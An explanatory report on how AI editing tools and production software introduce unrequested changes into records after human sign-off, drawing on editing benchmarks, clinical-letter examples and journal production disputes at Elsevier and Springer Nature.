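# Preventing silent unauthorized changes by AI tools after human sign-off

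## What does a sign-off approve, and how can an AI tool change the record afterwards?

A sign-off is a responsible person's approval of one particular version of a record. For example, an author returns corrected proofs to a journal, a lawyer clears a brief for filing, or a physician signs a clinical note. Researchers then cite the paper, the court reads the brief, and the next doctor prescribes from the note. The version these readers are entitled to rely on is the authoritative record, and they usually assume it is the version the signer saw.

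The record a reader sees may differ from the one the signer approved. Before it reaches the reader, software converts the file, corrects its language, lays it out, summarizes it or assigns codes to it. A program that acts on a record after sign-off is a downstream tool. Many of these tools follow fixed rules, but a growing number contain a language model, which produces text one small piece at a time and can return different words from the ones it received. The new words tend to be fluent, so readers can see little sign of a change on the page, and the signature still has the same name and date.

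In its records-management standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) lists four qualities that make a record authoritative evidence: authenticity, reliability, integrity and "useability". A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. Under a note in the standard, software can count as an "agent" if it routinely performs records processes, so an AI copy-editor that does this is under the same rules on alteration as a clerk.

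### A signed discharge letter

Consider an invented case. A hospital doctor signs a discharge letter, which the patient takes home and the family doctor files. Below the name of a new medicine, it reads: "Take 5 mg once daily. Do not restart ibuprofen." After the signature, an AI tool rewrites the letter in plainer language. The result could be any of these:

| Version | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
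| Signed | Take 5 mg once daily. Do not restart ibuprofen. | What the doctor approved |
| Harmless rewording | Take 5 mg once a day. Do not start taking ibuprofen again. | Same instructions |
| Changed dose | Take 50 mg once daily. Do not restart ibuprofen. | Ten times the dose |
| Lost "not" | Take 5 mg once daily. Do restart ibuprofen. | The opposite instruction |

The harmless version differs most from the signed one, while the tenfold overdose adds only one character, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. It therefore helps to mark in advance the protected content, which is the parts of a record that a tool must not change. Here, those are the dose, the drug name and the word "not".

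The scenario is realistic. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, researchers asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to rewrite a synthetic Italian discharge letter in simpler language while preserving the clinical content, and they used the output uncorrected. Two physicians on the team agreed fully that it contained nothing fabricated, but agreed less on its accuracy (81.8%) and completeness (90.9%). One synthetic letter isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that a tool can reword a letter extensively without inventing anything.

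Even harmless rewording can make a harmful change harder to notice. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made a single change of meaning in scientific passages on 80 topics, for instance to how often something happens or how certain it is. Four AI models then judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. When the surrounding prose was also reworded but the altered sentence was identical, the models wrongly approved the passage more often, by 23 to 60 percentage points depending on the model. The effect may not be the same size for human readers.

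### The steps between approval and use

After sign-off, a record can pass through several people and programs. An early step is conversion from one file format to another, as when the hospital's letter becomes a PDF or a set of fields in the family doctor's system. Copy-editing changes the wording to fit a house style, and formatting changes the layout, the references and sometimes the way numbers appear. In scholarly publishing, these steps lead to the version of record, which is the final published version of an article and the one to cite. They can introduce errors even without AI. Daily Nous' *Problems with Publishers Moving to AI-Based Production* relays a philosopher's complaint that paragraphs were deleted and the pronoun "one" was changed to "1". AI is suspected, but a crude replacement rule could also produce these errors.

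Summarizing and coding, by contrast, leave the signed text unchanged and produce a derived record from it, such as a referral summary, a billing code or a list of current medicines. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how a signed clinical note may be copied into a later note, summarized in a referral, or used in orders, registries and other AI tools. If the note has a dose wrong, the next medication list may repeat the error. The article is a short commentary and measures none of this, but it identifies why the order of the steps matters, which is that each step uses the previous step's output. Suppose a plain-language rewrite of a letter changes 5 mg to 50 mg, and a second tool builds the medication list from the rewritten letter. A pharmacist who checks the list against that letter will find that they match, because both contain the error.

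### Silent changes and unauthorized changes

A change is silent if nobody shows it to the person who approved the record or to those who rely on it. A change is unauthorized if neither the approver nor a rule agreed in advance has allowed it. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

The dangerous change is one that is both unauthorized and silent, such as a tool raising the dose to 50 mg without permission and without leaving a visible mark. If the hospital's doctors have agreed to a written rule under which software replaces "once daily" with "once a day" in every letter, that change is authorized even though the software leaves no mark. If the tool raises the dose to 50 mg without permission but shows the doctor and the patient a tracked change, with the old figure struck through, the edit is unauthorized but visible, and someone will probably telephone the ward.

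ISO also distinguishes unauthorized changes from silent ones. Its standard calls for protection against unauthorized alteration and separately requires that even authorized additions and deletions be "explicitly indicated and traceable".

Silent changes after approval also occur in scholarly publishing. *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) documents 163 cases in which a publisher changed an article after publication without issuing a correction note. The researchers expect that most cases remain undiscovered, since detection usually depends on a reader happening to compare two versions. Their account does not involve AI. The changes were all silent, but whether they were authorized depends on what the articles' authors and the journals' rules allowed, because the publisher controls the published version and made the changes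 itself.

### Three routes to a wrong record

**An AI tool can make a requested edit incorrectly.** For example, a doctor asks for a correction to one dose, and the tool changes the dose of the drug on the next line. Software engineering has the clearest measurements of this kind of failure because a program can check the outcome. In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, Davineni (2026) had language models change single values in configuration files, the text files that control how server software runs. In one arrangement, the model wrote a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, and a standard program applied it. With tolerant settings, that program accepted 96% of the patches from Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model. But 14% of the accepted patches put the change in the wrong place or damaged a neighboring line, with no error message to alert the user.

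An AI tool can make the edit a user requested but also change more of the text than that edit needs, which is called over-editing. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an extreme example from program code. The fault required a correction to one line, but GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, deleted five lines and inserted 60, and the result passed every test. Explicitly asking for as much of the original as possible to be kept reduced over-editing across the models studied by about a third on the paper's main measure, but did not eliminate it.

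Prose has no equivalent of the tests that show code still works after an edit. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked models to fix the surface errors in student essays without changing the content. One student had argued against self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, reversed the comparison by writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The edit kept the word "not", so a check that only counted negations would have missed the reversal.

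**A derived record can misstate its source.** A signed letter may still read 5 mg while the medication list made from it reads 50 mg, and checking the letter alone won't reveal the error. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that a team in Taiwan found its model sometimes produced an average body temperature that appeared nowhere in the source when extracting vital signs from nursing records. The team tightened the instructions and required a nurse to confirm each note, but still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so it took the model off that task and displayed the recorded values directly. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) describes a similar case in science, in which an experimental question-and-answer summary shown alongside a chemist's paper misrepresented the paper's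 findings.

A derived record can also mislead by leaving information out. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which examines AI-written discharge instructions, defines an omission as the absence of important clinical information that was in the reference text and is needed for safe care. A summary can drop the ibuprofen warning and still contain no false sentences. Sorin and Klang point out that omissions are hard to catch because a note does not show what is missing.

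### Regenerating a text and patching it

Why should a request to correct one comma put a dose at risk? The answer lies in how the edited text comes into being.

A find-and-replace command replaces every match for one string of characters with another string and changes nothing else. It can still do harm. For example, replacing "5 mg" with "10 mg" turns "25 mg" into "210 mg", because "25 mg" contains "5 mg". But the damage can occur only at a match, and the same command on the same file gives the same result every time.

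A language model that returns a whole edited document instead generates it one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, it uses the original, the instruction and the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary, then adds one, usually a high-scoring one. It generates the words that should stay the same in this way too. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, found that 74 to 98% of the tokens in correctly edited documents could have been copied from the input, line by line. In ordinary regeneration, the model produces all of these tokens again and can make an error at any of them.

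*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested exact copying from contracts, scientific papers and code. At each step, it measured the margin, defined as the score of the correct source token minus the highest score of any other token. The correct token usually had a large positive margin. Errors clustered where the margin was close to zero, typically when a plausible but wrong token scored slightly higher than the correct one. The tests used small open models, so the error rates are weak evidence about the largest systems.

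The longer a document is, the more likely a model is to make an error when copying it. If a model copied each token correctly with probability 0.9999, and errors were independent, it would reproduce a 2,000-token document exactly with probability 0.9999^2000, or about 82%. These figures are illustrative, and real errors are not independent. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model, sometimes returned nothing when the source was one character repeated. A discharge letter bears little resemblance to such strings, but accurate copying on average still doesn't guarantee an exact copy. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that neither the usual training objective nor the usual method of producing output ensures exact reproduction over long stretches.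 Training a model to be helpful and concise may even make it more likely to restructure the text.

The alternative is patching, in which the model specifies only the change and ordinary software applies it to the original file. Davineni compared patching with regeneration on 83 small edits, running each five times. When Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small Google model, rewrote the whole file, 97.6% of its outputs altered an unrelated line. Claude Sonnet 5 got the edit right in 97.6% of runs, but on six of the 83 edits it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. When a program located the exact characters of the old value and replaced only those, all 415 runs were correct. Nearly all the edits fell within a single file. The program was also given the correct change, so its perfect score shows that it carried out the edits correctly, but not whether anyone should have made them.

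Patching also depends on finding the right place. Liu built search-and-replace instructions from edits known to be correct, but they reproduced the intended document in only 81 to 94% of cases across the test collections, because some of the search text was ambiguous. Models with editing tools also don't necessarily make small edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models favored writing files over running code that might have made targeted changes, and they produced somewhat worse documents than they did without the tools. Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, trained small models to edit by moving a cursor, inserting and deleting, so that untouched text never passes through the model's output. These models beat matched rewriting models on a general editing score, but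 the rewriting models were better at leaving correct text alone. Patching limits where accidental changes can occur, but a model can still choose a bad edit.

An AI tool can make these changes without intending to. A model that is only generating likely text can turn a dose of 5 into 50, and the patient takes the same tablets whether or not the change was deliberate. Davineni writes, "Even a well-intentioned model is an untrusted diff author." Safeguards therefore have to catch ordinary errors, whether or not they would also stop a tool that was trying to deceive.

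### Diffs, hashes and audit trails

A diff is a computed list of every difference between two versions. A diff of the signed letter and the copy that reached the patient would include the extra zero among all the harmless rewordings, and a person would have to judge which differences matter.

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and different files almost certainly have different hashes. A pharmacy that has a trustworthy hash of the signed letter can confirm that its copy is identical, but it can't tell from a mismatch whether a space has moved or a dose has increased tenfold.

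An audit trail is a time-stamped log of changes to a record, showing who or what made each change and the text before and after it. For the letter, a useful entry would name the AI tool, give the time and show "5 mg" becoming "50 mg". An entry reading only "document updated" would give the pharmacist nothing to act on.

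## How often do language models change text that should have stayed the same?

To count unwanted changes, a researcher has to know what a document should look like after a correct edit. Experts could make every edit by hand for comparison, but that is expensive, especially in specialist formats. In April 2026, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published a method that avoids the need for expert edits by requesting only edits that a second edit can undo. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. If the model does both steps correctly, the merged ledger matches the original, so any difference between them is an error the model introduced.

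The DELEGATE-52 benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and sheet music. Each environment contains a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible tasks, and related files the model doesn't need. Every edit happens in a fresh session, so the model can't look back at the original when it reverses a change. The researchers tested 19 models on ten round trips in a row, each consisting of an edit and its reversal, for a total of 20 edits.

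After each round trip, a program computes the reconstruction score after k edits, RS@k:

RS@k = sim(original document, document after k/2 round trips)

Here, sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, which the researchers report as a percentage. Comparing the text character by character would be misleading, because 200 g of butter is the same as 0.2 kg but very different from 800 g. The researchers therefore wrote a parser for each domain, which turns the text into structured data, and a rule for scoring that data. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each account for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Shuffling the ingredient list doesn't lower the score, but quadrupling the butter lowers it a lot.

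### Twenty edits in a row

These are the results for the three strongest models:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Score after 20 edits if the first loss had repeated | Runs with a large failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72.2% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.6% | 55.2% |

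A large failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. The fourth column shows where a model would have ended if it had kept the same share of its score in all ten round trips as in the first. Gemini kept 96.8% in the first, which gives 0.968^10, or about 72%. It ended at 80.9%, so later round trips did less damage on average.

One likely reason is that the average combines documents that degrade at very different rates. Suppose half the documents are never damaged and the other half lose 6.4% in each round trip. The average loss in the first round trip is then 3.2%, the same as Gemini's. After ten, the average score is about 76%, because the undamaged half still has its full score. Losses can still continue over more edits, and in a longer run GPT 5.4's score fell below 60% by the hundredth edit.

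The failure counts also suggest that the damage is uneven. About 62% of Gemini's runs got through all 20 edits without a large failure. Most round trips returned the document almost intact, but occasionally a single one lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more. These rare failures account for about 80% of the damage. The stronger models made small errors much as the weaker ones did, but they had large failures later and in fewer round trips.

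This makes a short trial of a tool unreliable. In the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini's runs and 13.9% of GPT 5.4's had a large failure. If a hospital tried five documents and the failures were independent, it would see no large failure about 71% of the time at Gemini's rate and 47% of the time at GPT 5.4's, and could easily conclude that the tool was safe.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. These errors can be harder to notice, because a wrong figure in a table doesn't shorten the document the way a missing section does.

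Python code was the only domain in which most models reached 98% after 20 edits, the researchers' threshold for being ready for delegated work. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved it without loss. Gemini reached the threshold in 11 of the 52 domains. The models generally did better on code and highly structured files than on natural language, which suggests that discharge letters and legal briefs are at greater risk. Laban and colleagues connect this pattern to earlier findings that models are strongest where a program can check their answers during training.

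The four models that also worked with file and code tools lost about 6 more points on average after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%. However, the setup was basic, and newer models used code more. GPT 5.4 used it for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for the older GPT 4.1. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score to 77.8%.

The researchers also tested whether other methods could replace the parsers. They had GPT 5.4 judge how similar the documents were, and tried generic measures of text similarity. None of these explained more than 25% of the variation in the parsers' scores, a correlation of about 0.5 at best. An organization that relies on a model to confirm that nothing important changed may therefore miss much of the damage. Parsers suit ledgers and recipes better than free prose, because no program can reliably extract every claim from prose.

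### Why the 25% figure does not describe a copy-edit

The study's best-known result is that leading models corrupt an average of 25% of document content. That figure is the mean loss of the three models in the table after 20 edits: (19.1 + 26.9 + 28.5) / 3 = 24.8. It is not a forecast that an AI copy-editor will damage a quarter of an accepted paper.

A copy-edit is usually one pass. The same three models lost an average of 4.9% after the first round trip, which consists of two edits. The tasks were also much harder than correcting commas, because the researchers chose edits that transform a document in depth. Splitting, merging and classifying caused more trouble than local changes to the text. A loss of 25 points also doesn't mean that 25% of the words are wrong, since a recipe that lost all its tips would lose 20 points even if the tips were only two short lines.

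Some features of the benchmark make it too lenient, however. If a model puts a travel expense in the office supplies file, merging the files restores the ledger and the error doesn't affect the score, although anyone who used the intermediate files would have relied on a wrong record. The documents were also shorter than many papers and briefs, and each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7% after two edits and 3.6% after 20.

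*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft's May 2026 response to public discussion of the study, describes the benchmark as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34% over 20 edits, and at less than 1% for Python. Microsoft adds that the score doesn't measure whether a model completed its task or satisfied the user, and that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialized software.

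That is a fair objection to using the 25% figure as an error rate for products. But Microsoft doesn't report how much those extra steps help, and it confirms that the errors concern meaning rather than formatting or style. For a signed record, the study's first-round results are more relevant. They show that a strong model can seriously damage a document within two edits, though it usually doesn't.

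### Newer models and office files

Scores for models from spring 2026 go out of date quickly. On DELEGATE-52, OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later. Tests of newer models use other benchmarks, so their scores can't be compared with these, but they show how current tools handle ordinary office files.

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight AI agents on 642 edits to Microsoft Word documents. A simple task was to make one word bold, and a harder one was to insert a chart and then label it. A program checked whether the requested change was there and whether specified parts of the surrounding document were unchanged. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 87.1% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6, running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 66.7%. Three people averaged 82.8% on the same tasks. On tasks that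 combined several edits, the people scored 69.4% and Opus 5 scored 84.4%.

The best model was already more reliable than the human participants at operating Word. It failed in the remaining 12.9% of cases, but not necessarily by altering other text. An agent also fails if it doesn't make the requested edit or makes it in the wrong form, for example by typing bullet characters instead of creating a list. The test documents contained only what each task needed, which left little other text to damage. The preservation checks were also specific to each task, so a change elsewhere could go unnoticed.

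Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, looked more directly at what happens to the rest of a file. Their benchmark of 170 spreadsheet, presentation and document tasks separates the requested changes from the content an agent must leave alone. In the results they froze on September 26, 2026, Codex with a model labeled gpt-6-sol made every requested change correctly on the 50 easy tasks. In eight of the files, all spreadsheets, it also made a hidden worksheet visible. That may be harmless, but a file's owner can have good reasons for hiding a sheet, and a reviewer who checked only the requested cells would have approved all eight files.

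On the 70 medium tasks, Codex made all the requested changes correctly in 49 files, but five of those (10.2%) still failed the full check. For WorkBuddy, another office agent, the figure was eight out of 45 (17.8%). Several of WorkBuddy's errors would matter in a contract or a financial record. When asked to change a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, it did so but dropped the condition that the invoice had to be compliant. In a spreadsheet, it reportedly replaced a formula for an average with the current value, so the average would no longer update when the data changed.

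No agent fully passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which required consistent changes across a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. In all 49 sets of files that Codex delivered in a readable form, the checking program found a difference in document text outside the requested changes. Wu and Wu warn that the program may reject legitimate alternatives because it sometimes looks for exact wording, and no independent reviewers have judged the outputs. The counts also don't distinguish trivial differences from serious ones. The results on the easy tasks are more convincing because the researchers compared the files before and after and identified the change.

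*DocOps*, a benchmark from July 2026, uses the term "destructive editing" for cases where an agent completes a local edit but breaks formulas, styles, headings or protected reference content elsewhere in the file. It distinguishes this from a failure to understand the task.

### How much more than necessary?

In their September 2026 study of over-editing, Zhu and colleagues planted one or two small errors in each of 400 working Python functions and asked models to fix them. The minimal correct repair is to undo the planted errors, so it is known in advance. It changes a single token in half the tasks and never touches more than two lines.

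They then compared the size of each model's repair with the size of the minimal one:

excess distance = d(model's repair, faulty code) − d(minimal repair, faulty code)

The distance d between two versions of a function is the number of tokens a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If a faulty function has 100 tokens and one is wrong, the minimal repair has a distance of 0.01. A model that fixes the error but replaces 20 tokens in total has a distance of 0.20, so its excess distance over the minimal repair is 0.19. This is close to the measured average of 0.195 across leading models, counting only repairs that passed the tests.

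Instructing the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered that average to 0.131, and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed because its edits were already small. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably reduced over-editing.

A token count is useful only if it agrees with what people consider an unnecessary edit. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of correct repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority agreed, they found the repair with the lower excess distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess distance, about 82% of those that could be judged clearly contained unnecessary edits. The others were valid fixes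 that took a different approach.

A repair could pass the tests and still change how a function behaved. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to classify 530 repairs that passed the tests but had a very high excess distance. It classified 34.7% of them as changing the function's outputs or its effects on other data.

These results come from short code functions, averaging about ten executable lines, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a medical note. The researchers suggest that when someone tells a model that a text contains an error, it may treat the correct parts as suspect too. This could also happen outside code, such as when someone asks a model to proofread an approved letter.

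### Corrections to prose

Prose rarely has a single correct edit, so researchers compare models with human correctors. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, May 2026) made this comparison on 450 essays by learners of English, which experts had corrected with as few changes as possible. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, to correct the grammar. They then computed the word error rate, which is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's version into the experts' version, divided by the length of the experts' version.

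| Version of the essay | Word error rate against the experts' version |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected original | 13.0% |
| Specialized minimal-edit system | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to correct grammar | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to paraphrase | 54.2% |

GPT-4o mini fixed errors in the essays, but it also reworded so much correct text that its versions were twice as far from the experts' version as the uncorrected essays were. In one sentence, the experts' correction reads "most learners search for an online method", and the model's reads "most learners look for online methods". The meaning is nearly the same, and the rewording was unnecessary. Some of the distance will also come from acceptable alternatives to the experts' choices, so 26.3% is not a rate of mistakes.

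Newer models do this too, at least when given a simple instruction. Karpo and Chernodub's *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (September 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models on standard collections of learner essays. When Gemini was asked simply to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, nearly half of its edits on one test set did not match those of human annotators (a precision of about 53%).

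The researchers then told the models to make minimal edits, listed 25 types of error they were allowed to correct, gave examples, and sent sentences in batches instead of one at a time. Gemini's precision rose to 74%, then to 82% after the researchers refined the instructions further. Increasing the batch size from one sentence to 120 raised the share of sentences that Gemini left untouched from 34% to 51%. The researchers suspect that a model processing many sentences has less attention left for stylistic changes, but they haven't tested this.

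Before the researchers added examples, the instruction to edit minimally lowered the share of real errors the models corrected by 6 to 22 percentage points. In the code study, by contrast, a similar instruction slightly improved the repairs. A publisher that tells its tool to leave correct text alone may therefore have to accept more remaining typos. Even at 82% precision, almost one edit in five differs from what the annotators did. Another way to filter out such edits is to generate several corrections and keep only the edits that enough of them share, as Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) propose in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*.

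Models also change text they should leave alone when editing scientific writing. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (June 2026) describes a test in which models were asked to improve the same part of an abstract that a human writer had edited. The models often changed sentences outside that part. Specifying the scope helped, but their edits were still significantly larger than the human ones. The researchers add that a person would find this hard to spot by eye, especially in longer texts.

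### When a correction changes the meaning

An unnecessary synonym is usually only a nuisance, but a language correction can also change what the author claims. There is weaker evidence on how often that happens. Uluslu and colleagues compared the meaning of the human and AI corrections using an automatic similarity measure that gives identical texts a score of 1. The grammar corrections scored 0.924 and the paraphrases 0.847, which suggests that most of the content survived. But the essays averaged 193 words, and losing a single "not" would probably make little difference to such a score.

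Abdulhai and colleagues, whose March 2026 study includes the grammar edit that reversed a student's comparison of benefits and drawbacks, also looked for changes of meaning in 86 student essays on self-driving cars. The students had written the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised them after feedback from an expert. Three small models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, revised the same first drafts under instructions that ranged from minimal edits to expansion. To compare the results, the researchers turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.

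The models changed the essays more than the students did in their own revisions, and mostly in the same way, whereas the students' changes varied. This was true even when the models were told to make only necessary corrections or to fix only surface errors. Under the minimal-edit instruction, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns, which made the essays less personal without anyone asking for that. In the example with the reversed comparison, the model also added a claim to the student's passage that tension over the new cars would last until production costs fell.

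These results don't establish how often a pure grammar check changes a conclusion. In the main comparison, the models also received the expert's feedback, which could include advice on claims and evidence. Feedback such as "strengthen your argument" conflicts with an instruction to "fix only the grammar", and this conflict may explain some of the larger changes. Embeddings reflect both style and content, so a shift in an embedding doesn't show that a claim has become false. The individual examples are stronger evidence, but they only prove that such changes occur. The larger models available at the time may have done better.

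The excess distance and the word error rate can't fill this gap, because they measure only the size of an edit. In an example from Kaliutau, an AI editor changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Both measures would register only a one-word change, but if the true value is 1.49 percent, the edit makes a true sentence false.

### Images

AI tools can also change parts of an image that should have stayed the same. Tangermann reports in *New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper* that two doctors in Beijing withdrew a case report after they used an AI tool to move a ruler to the top of a clinical photograph and the numbers on its scale came out in a nonsensical order. The doctors altered the photograph before submission. They told Tangermann that moving the ruler had scrambled the numbers and that they had changed no other clinical content.

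Laban and colleagues also ran a small version of their round-trip test on images, with nine models and six visual environments. No model scored above 65% after two edits, while the best text models scored higher than that after 20.

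## What has happened to papers between acceptance and publication?

When a journal accepts a paper, its editor approves a manuscript, but the article that readers later cite is a different file. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body, has a recommended practice, first issued in 2008, that names the stages in between. Journals differ in the details, but the path usually looks like this:

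| Stage | What happens to the text | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted manuscript | The author has revised it after peer review | The journal's editor |
| Proof | The publisher or a contractor edits it, converts it and lays it out | The author, who answers queries and marks corrections |
| Version of record | The publisher or contractor enters the corrections, and the publisher releases the article | The publisher, often without showing the author another proof |
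| Corrected version of record | The publisher fixes an error found after publication | The editor or publisher, under the journal's policy |

The conversion step usually turns the author's file into XML, a format that labels each title, paragraph and reference so that software can build a web page and a PDF from it. The author sees the result as a proof and approves it with the corrections marked on it, but software then processes the file at least once more before anyone else reads it.

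### Lost capitals at the *Journal of Human Evolution*

In autumn 2023, Elsevier produced proofs for the *Journal of Human Evolution* in which proper nouns had lost their capital letters, including the names of countries, archaeological sites and geological epochs. Genus and species names had lost their italics. The editors had formatted these names correctly in the accepted manuscripts, and they say it took them six months to get this fixed. Capitals can affect meaning in this field, since geologists write "Early Pleistocene" for a formally defined span of time and "early Pleistocene" for a looser one.

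The editors made the case public on December 26, 2024, when all but one member of the editorial board resigned. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Evolution journal editors resign en masse to protest Elsevier changes* (2024), they blamed AI that Elsevier had introduced into production without consulting or informing them. They said AI processing was still changing the meaning and formatting of manuscripts. They also objected to the loss of their copy editor, publication charges of $3,990 and Elsevier's growing control over the board.

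Elsevier replied, "We do not use AI in our production processes" (Retraction Watch, *Elsevier denies AI use in response to evolution journal board resignations*, January 2025). It said that a trial of a new production workflow had accidentally introduced the formatting errors, and that the company had returned to the old workflow earlier in 2024.

The editors thought otherwise because of what Elsevier had told them. In Science Friday's *Why Editors At Scientific Journals Are Resigning En Masse* (2025), Andrea Taylor, one of the two editors-in-chief who resigned, said that Elsevier told her and her co-editor in a virtual meeting in autumn 2023 that the faults were somehow related to AI software it was trying to train. She accepted that they might have been misinformed. NeuroDojo's *Elsevier turns generative AI loose on manuscripts for no discernable reason* (2024), a blog post with later updates,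 quotes a report in *Science* in which another former editor-in-chief, Clément Zanolli, gives the same account. The blog notes that Elsevier told *Science* about the trial but did not repeat its denial that AI was involved.

The errors alone don't show whether AI caused them. In Language Log's *AI copy editing crapping?*, the linguist Mark Liberman suggests that a system trained on text without capitals or formatting could have learned to remove them, while a commenter thinks ordinary bad software is more likely. A simple "sentence case" command, which lowercases everything except the first letter of a sentence, would also remove the capitals from proper nouns. The errors are also uniform, whereas language models tend to make scattered errors when they copy text.

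AI involvement is therefore plausible but unproven. The case for it rests on what the editors say Elsevier told them, and Elsevier denies it. Both sides agree that a new production process damaged papers the editors had already approved. Authors seem to have known even less than the editors. Hawks writes in *A sad end for the Journal of Human Evolution* that he had published four articles there in two years and remembers no notice about AI in production, although the journal required authors to declare their own use of AI.

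### Six rounds of proofs at *Synthese*

The *Synthese* complaint became public in about January 2026, judging by comments that mention New Year's resolutions and "this past autumn". Harry Lloyd, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, wrote to the philosophy news site Daily Nous about Straive, a contractor that handles production for Springer Nature journals. Besides the deleted paragraphs and the pronoun "one" changed to "1", Lloyd reported that Straive had deleted possessive apostrophes, removed grammatically necessary connecting words and failed to typeset basic mathematics. One of his articles in *Synthese* went through six rounds of proofs and was still published with errors.

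Jeffrey White, who directs about 20 associate editors at another Springer Nature journal, *AI & Society*, replied that his journal had seen similar problems over the preceding months. At first he had blamed authors for using language models to compile their reference lists, but the journal then learned that the errors came from Straive. White had sent feedback about how Straive's staff handled correspondence and received no response. He said that editors have no choice about which contractor they use.

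White suspected a language model as soon as he knew the errors came from production, and he thanked Daily Nous "for the confirmation". But the post confirmed only that Straive uses AI in its business, not which software handled Lloyd's articles. The editor-in-chief of another Springer journal later wrote that errors were appearing after copy-editing, and that learning of Straive's AI use from the post "explains a lot". The editors' accounts are good evidence of when the errors appeared, but their agreement about the cause adds little because they are partly relying on the same post.

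Some circumstantial evidence suggests that AI caused the errors. Straive's *Redefining Science & Research Publishing Solutions with Data & AI* advertises aiKira GenX, a product for the steps from acceptance to publication, and an author whose book on William Blake went through Straive described its system as "agentic" AI. Other testimony points to older causes. The co-editor of an Oxford University Press volume had similar trouble with Straive in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proofs printed one logical symbol in four different ways, and a request to rename "Chapter 3.4" as "Chapter 4" produced "Chapter 3.4: Chapter 4". Another author kept receiving proofs of the wrong draft for almost three months, which sounds like a file-handling mistake. The philosopher Brian Weatherson thought the errors were much worse than those an ordinary commercial language model would make.

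The Daily Nous post includes no reply from Straive or Springer Nature. Springer Nature's March 2026 press release, *Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process*, describes nearly 60 AI tools. Its summary lists screening, editorial evaluation, retention and research integrity, but not typesetting, so it doesn't help explain Lloyd's proofs.

Even an author who asks directly may not be able to find out whether AI was used. In *Move over for AI*, Bruisch discusses image descriptions that Straive supplied for a history book with Cambridge University Press in 2025. One left a specialist German word untranslated, and another, for a graph, was five lines of numbers. The publisher apologized and said that AI had not produced them. Bruisch couldn't prove otherwise and wrote new descriptions.

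### What author proofs catch and miss

Proofs are the main reason these errors did not all reach readers. An author who reads a proof will usually notice a missing paragraph or a country name in lower case, and object. *PLOS ONE*, a very large open-access journal, was preparing to correct about 1,000 published papers in 2024 when it announced that it would add a proof step for authors, as Retraction Watch's *Who you calling ‘bignose’?* reports. Pesquisa FAPESP's *PLOS ONE changes publication process to reduce number of corrections* describes the new process as a way to reduce such corrections.

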